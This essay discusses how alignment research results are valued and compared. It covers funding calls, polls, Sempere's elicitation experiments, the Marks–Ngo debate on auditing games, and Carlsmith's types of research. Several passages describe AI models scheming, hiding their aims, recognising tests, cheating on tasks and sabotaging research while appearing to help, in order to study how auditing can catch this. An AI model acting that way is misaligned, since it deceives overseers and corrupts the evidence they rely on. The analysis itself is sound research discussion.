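Funders show their priorities through what they pay for. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these included experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Funding choices also influence the other rankings, because grants lead to papers that reviews then cover, and survey organisers invite the researchers who wrote them. Agreement between a funder, a review and a survey is therefore weaker evidence than if the three were independent.

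Community polls are quick, but respondents may interpret the same statement differently. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked a panel of 14 researchers, and then readers of a forum, how much they agreed with a set of short statements. One statement was that benchmarks will become useless because models recognise tests. A footnote defined "useless" as no longer providing evidence about how models behave outside evaluation. One reader replied that his answer could still range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how many benchmarks the statement meant and how useless they had to be. Another had changed an answer considerably after learning what the organisers meant by a question.

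### How much better is one result than another?

A ranking shows which of two results someone prefers, but a funder also needs to know by how much. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere, then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tested whether people can judge this. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair, they used an app to estimate how many times as valuable one document was as the other.

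The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed about how much more valuable some were than others. One researcher judged the most valuable document to be worth about 126,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion.

Individual raters also contradicted themselves. If someone's answers are consistent, the ratios along a chain should multiply to give the direct comparison. One rater's chain between two documents came to

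$$2 \times 100 \times 2 = 400$$

but when he compared the two directly, he put the ratio at 33. Another rater, who was trying hard to be consistent, still had one pair that came out at 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. The app took the geometric mean of such estimates. For example, routes giving 60, 20 and 25 average to (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31. Averaging reduces random error, but it can't correct a mistake that all the raters share.

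Comparing a forum comment with Shannon's paper is an extreme test. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) gave raters the easier task of valuing nine grants that were four years old and all aimed at reducing risk from AI. Five of the raters estimated the value of each grant by two methods, the app and a tree of comparisons that led up to a common unit, a year of Paul Christiano's work. Each estimate was a range that the rater was 90% sure contained the true value. In 19 of 45 cases, a rater's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

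After an hour's discussion, the raters mostly agreed. Their final ranges for a grant to Oxford researchers working on AI governance all overlapped, but one ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost any other estimate. Another ran from −16 to 54, so that rater thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, because the raters might have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. A second group, working separately, could help show which of these happened.

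For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step in a theory of impact. His quick example for the Oxford group assumes a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it. The group's work then raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The reduction in risk should be

$$0.12 \times 0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.16\%$$

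Sempere's answer is half that, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, the answer rose to 0.52%. This method isn't very precise either, but a reader can find the mistake and dispute each number, which isn't possible when someone only states that one grant is worth 3.3 times another.

### The number that alignment lacks

In August 2025, Marks argued that alignment researchers have to rely on this kind of judgement because they lack a trusted measure of progress. People who design network architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and people who work on reinforcement learning algorithms try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Neither measure is perfect, but researchers in those fields mostly agree that improving it is progress. An alignment researcher who stopped a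 model from cheating on its tasks but left it just as sycophantic might not know whether that was progress on alignment or only a useful patch.

Marks thinks this makes the field hard to grow, because newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which research directions are working, so people argue and defer to a few prominent thinkers, who may be wrong. Individual researchers also struggle to tell whether their own projects are succeeding, and may get no clear signal until they see how others receive the paper.

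As a remedy, Marks proposes measuring how often an AI agent succeeds at auditing games. A new tool counts as progress if it raises the agent's success rate. For instance, researchers who study "model diffing", or how two models differ, usually check whether the differences they find look real. Marks would have them give their tool to an agent and see whether the agent more often discovers, say, that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned.

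Marks claimed only that this number is the right kind of measure. At the time, only one high-quality environment for open-ended audits existed, and building its model had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work. AuditBench has since added 56 models. A good measure would also need to include flaws that nobody planted. One could audit a released model, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for being sycophantic, and check whether the audit finds the problems that users discovered.

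Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed. He argued that great science produces new ways of describing the world, which existing metrics can't measure. His example was that predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. He thinks alignment is a problem because machine learning researchers pursue numerical results and neglect deep explanations of how AI thinks. He considers bad metrics worse than none, because they mislead people. The conditions that worry Marks seem healthy to him. He thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else rather than optimise a proxy that someone else designed.

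Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a very good way to show that an insight is real. Marks gave the example of physicists in 1945, who proved that they understood the atom by producing a far bigger explosion than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and was not asking people to invent metrics in general, but said that if Ngo thought auditing games were a bad metric, he should explain what was wrong with them.

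I think this reply largely succeeds, because Ngo's argument applies to any problem set in advance, with or without a metric. But he is right about the danger. SAE researchers tracked reconstruction error, but they needed a different metric, the score of a linear probe, to see how little SAEs helped on a practical task. That history supports Ngo on bad metrics and Marks on good ones, but it gives little guidance on how to distinguish them beforehand. Forum readers were also divided, with Ngo's first comment at 24 points and the reply at 21 a month after the exchange.

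Fabien Roger thought most of the value lies in building good model organisms, and that the agents matter less. He expected a tool either to solve a given case almost completely or to barely help, so a rise from 50% to 60% would mean little. Progress would then consist of separate tricks for separate kinds of flaw, unlike progress in capabilities, where many small gains add up. Marks agreed that the model organisms are the hard part, but answered that the agents make the game repeatable. AuditBench later gave each some support. For one model, the best tools took the agent from almost never finding the flaw to almost always finding it, as Roger would expect, but other tools fell in between.

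Ryan Greenblatt thought the proposal was reasonable but worried that the test models would be too different from the ones he fears. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so provoking them in conversation works very well, but he does not expect that to work on the models that worry him most. He also noted that a tool might help an AI agent a lot by making up for its lack of initiative, but hardly help a person, who could just try harder.

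### Why some results are easier to rank

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can judge it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", such as most of biology, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative or an explanation fits the data, but further experiments can settle many disputes. He includes mathematics in this second group because people are good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer.

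Alignment includes all of these. Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy is number-go-up work. Most experiments on model organisms are normal science. Early proposals for supervising AI through debate were conceptual, as are many descriptions of how a catastrophe might happen. A question can also move from one group to another. Because models have improved, researchers can now test some ideas about debate and deception that they could once only discuss.

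Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual work, where disagreements can persist indefinitely. The hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe raise the same problem. The 2025 survey is partly consistent with this, since respondents agreed most about areas with concrete aims, such as monitoring agents. But they also disagreed sharply about data centre security, which isn't conceptual work, so the difficulty of judging conceptual work can't fully explain why researchers disagree.

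This helps explain why a fine-tuning result seems easier to rank than an interpretability result. The invented laboratory's honesty data produces a deception rate that anyone can compare with a rival's. Researchers need follow-up experiments to know whether an explanation of why the model lied is right. The fine-tuning result's advantage shrinks when researchers ask how much either result reduces severe risk, because no current experiment can fully check the answer. Carlsmith regards a safety case as partly conceptual, even when all the evidence in it comes from experiments.

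A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter had found very different figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals, and someone has to work out what each experiment measured before anyone can draw conclusions from the data. This seems right, and it applies to alignment too. Anthropic got an 8% misalignment rate in an experiment that steered Sonnet 4.5, but the meaning of that result depends on what the steering removed.

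People also disagree about how much conceptual work matters. Carlsmith reports that some consider it basically the only kind that matters and others consider it irrelevant. He is cautiously optimistic that experiments like today's are most of what people need to build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best humans, but he expects that making a superintelligence safe will also take conceptual advances. Someone who expects to need those advances sooner will give less credit to a good experimental result.

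### How hard people think alignment is

Researchers can agree about every experiment and still rank the results differently because they expect different things of future models. According to Carlsmith, if we can rule out scheming, experiments on behaviour can be extremely powerful evidence of how a model will act elsewhere, even without much insight into its internals. If models scheme, they can distort those experiments, and perhaps some readings of their internals, so the same behavioural result deserves much less weight. Scheming models can also do deliberately poor research while appearing to help.

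In his comments to Marks, Greenblatt treated hidden aims as the possibility to prepare for. Marks took a less stark position, writing that RLHF usually works well on current models but sometimes fails. He wanted general solutions that would also fix failures nobody had targeted. By that standard, a fine-tuning method deserves credit mainly for improvements beyond those its own test measures.

Suppose the honesty data prevents 10 units of severe harm if ordinary training nearly suffices, but only 1 unit if capable models hide their aims. A tool for detecting hidden aims prevents 2 units in the first case and 16 in the second. If *q* is the probability that capable models hide their aims, the expected values are

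$$\text{honesty data} = 10 - 9q, \qquad \text{detection tool} = 2 + 14q$$

The data and the tool are equally valuable when *q* is about 35%. Someone who puts *q* at 10% values the data at 9.1 and the tool at 3.4, while someone who puts it at 60% values them at 4.6 and 10.4. To agree, these two people would need evidence about *q*, such as whether models start to hide their aims as they become more capable, rather than more precise measurements of the deception rate.

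Even an optimist might not rank the honesty data first. Greenblatt thinks there is a decent chance that very powerful models will still be bad at concealing their intentions, but that preparing for such models is less useful because they would be much easier to audit. If ordinary training nearly suffices, developers might soon find an equally good fix without the honesty data. If this lowers the data's value in that case from 10 units to 3, the detection tool ranks higher whenever *q* is above about 6%.
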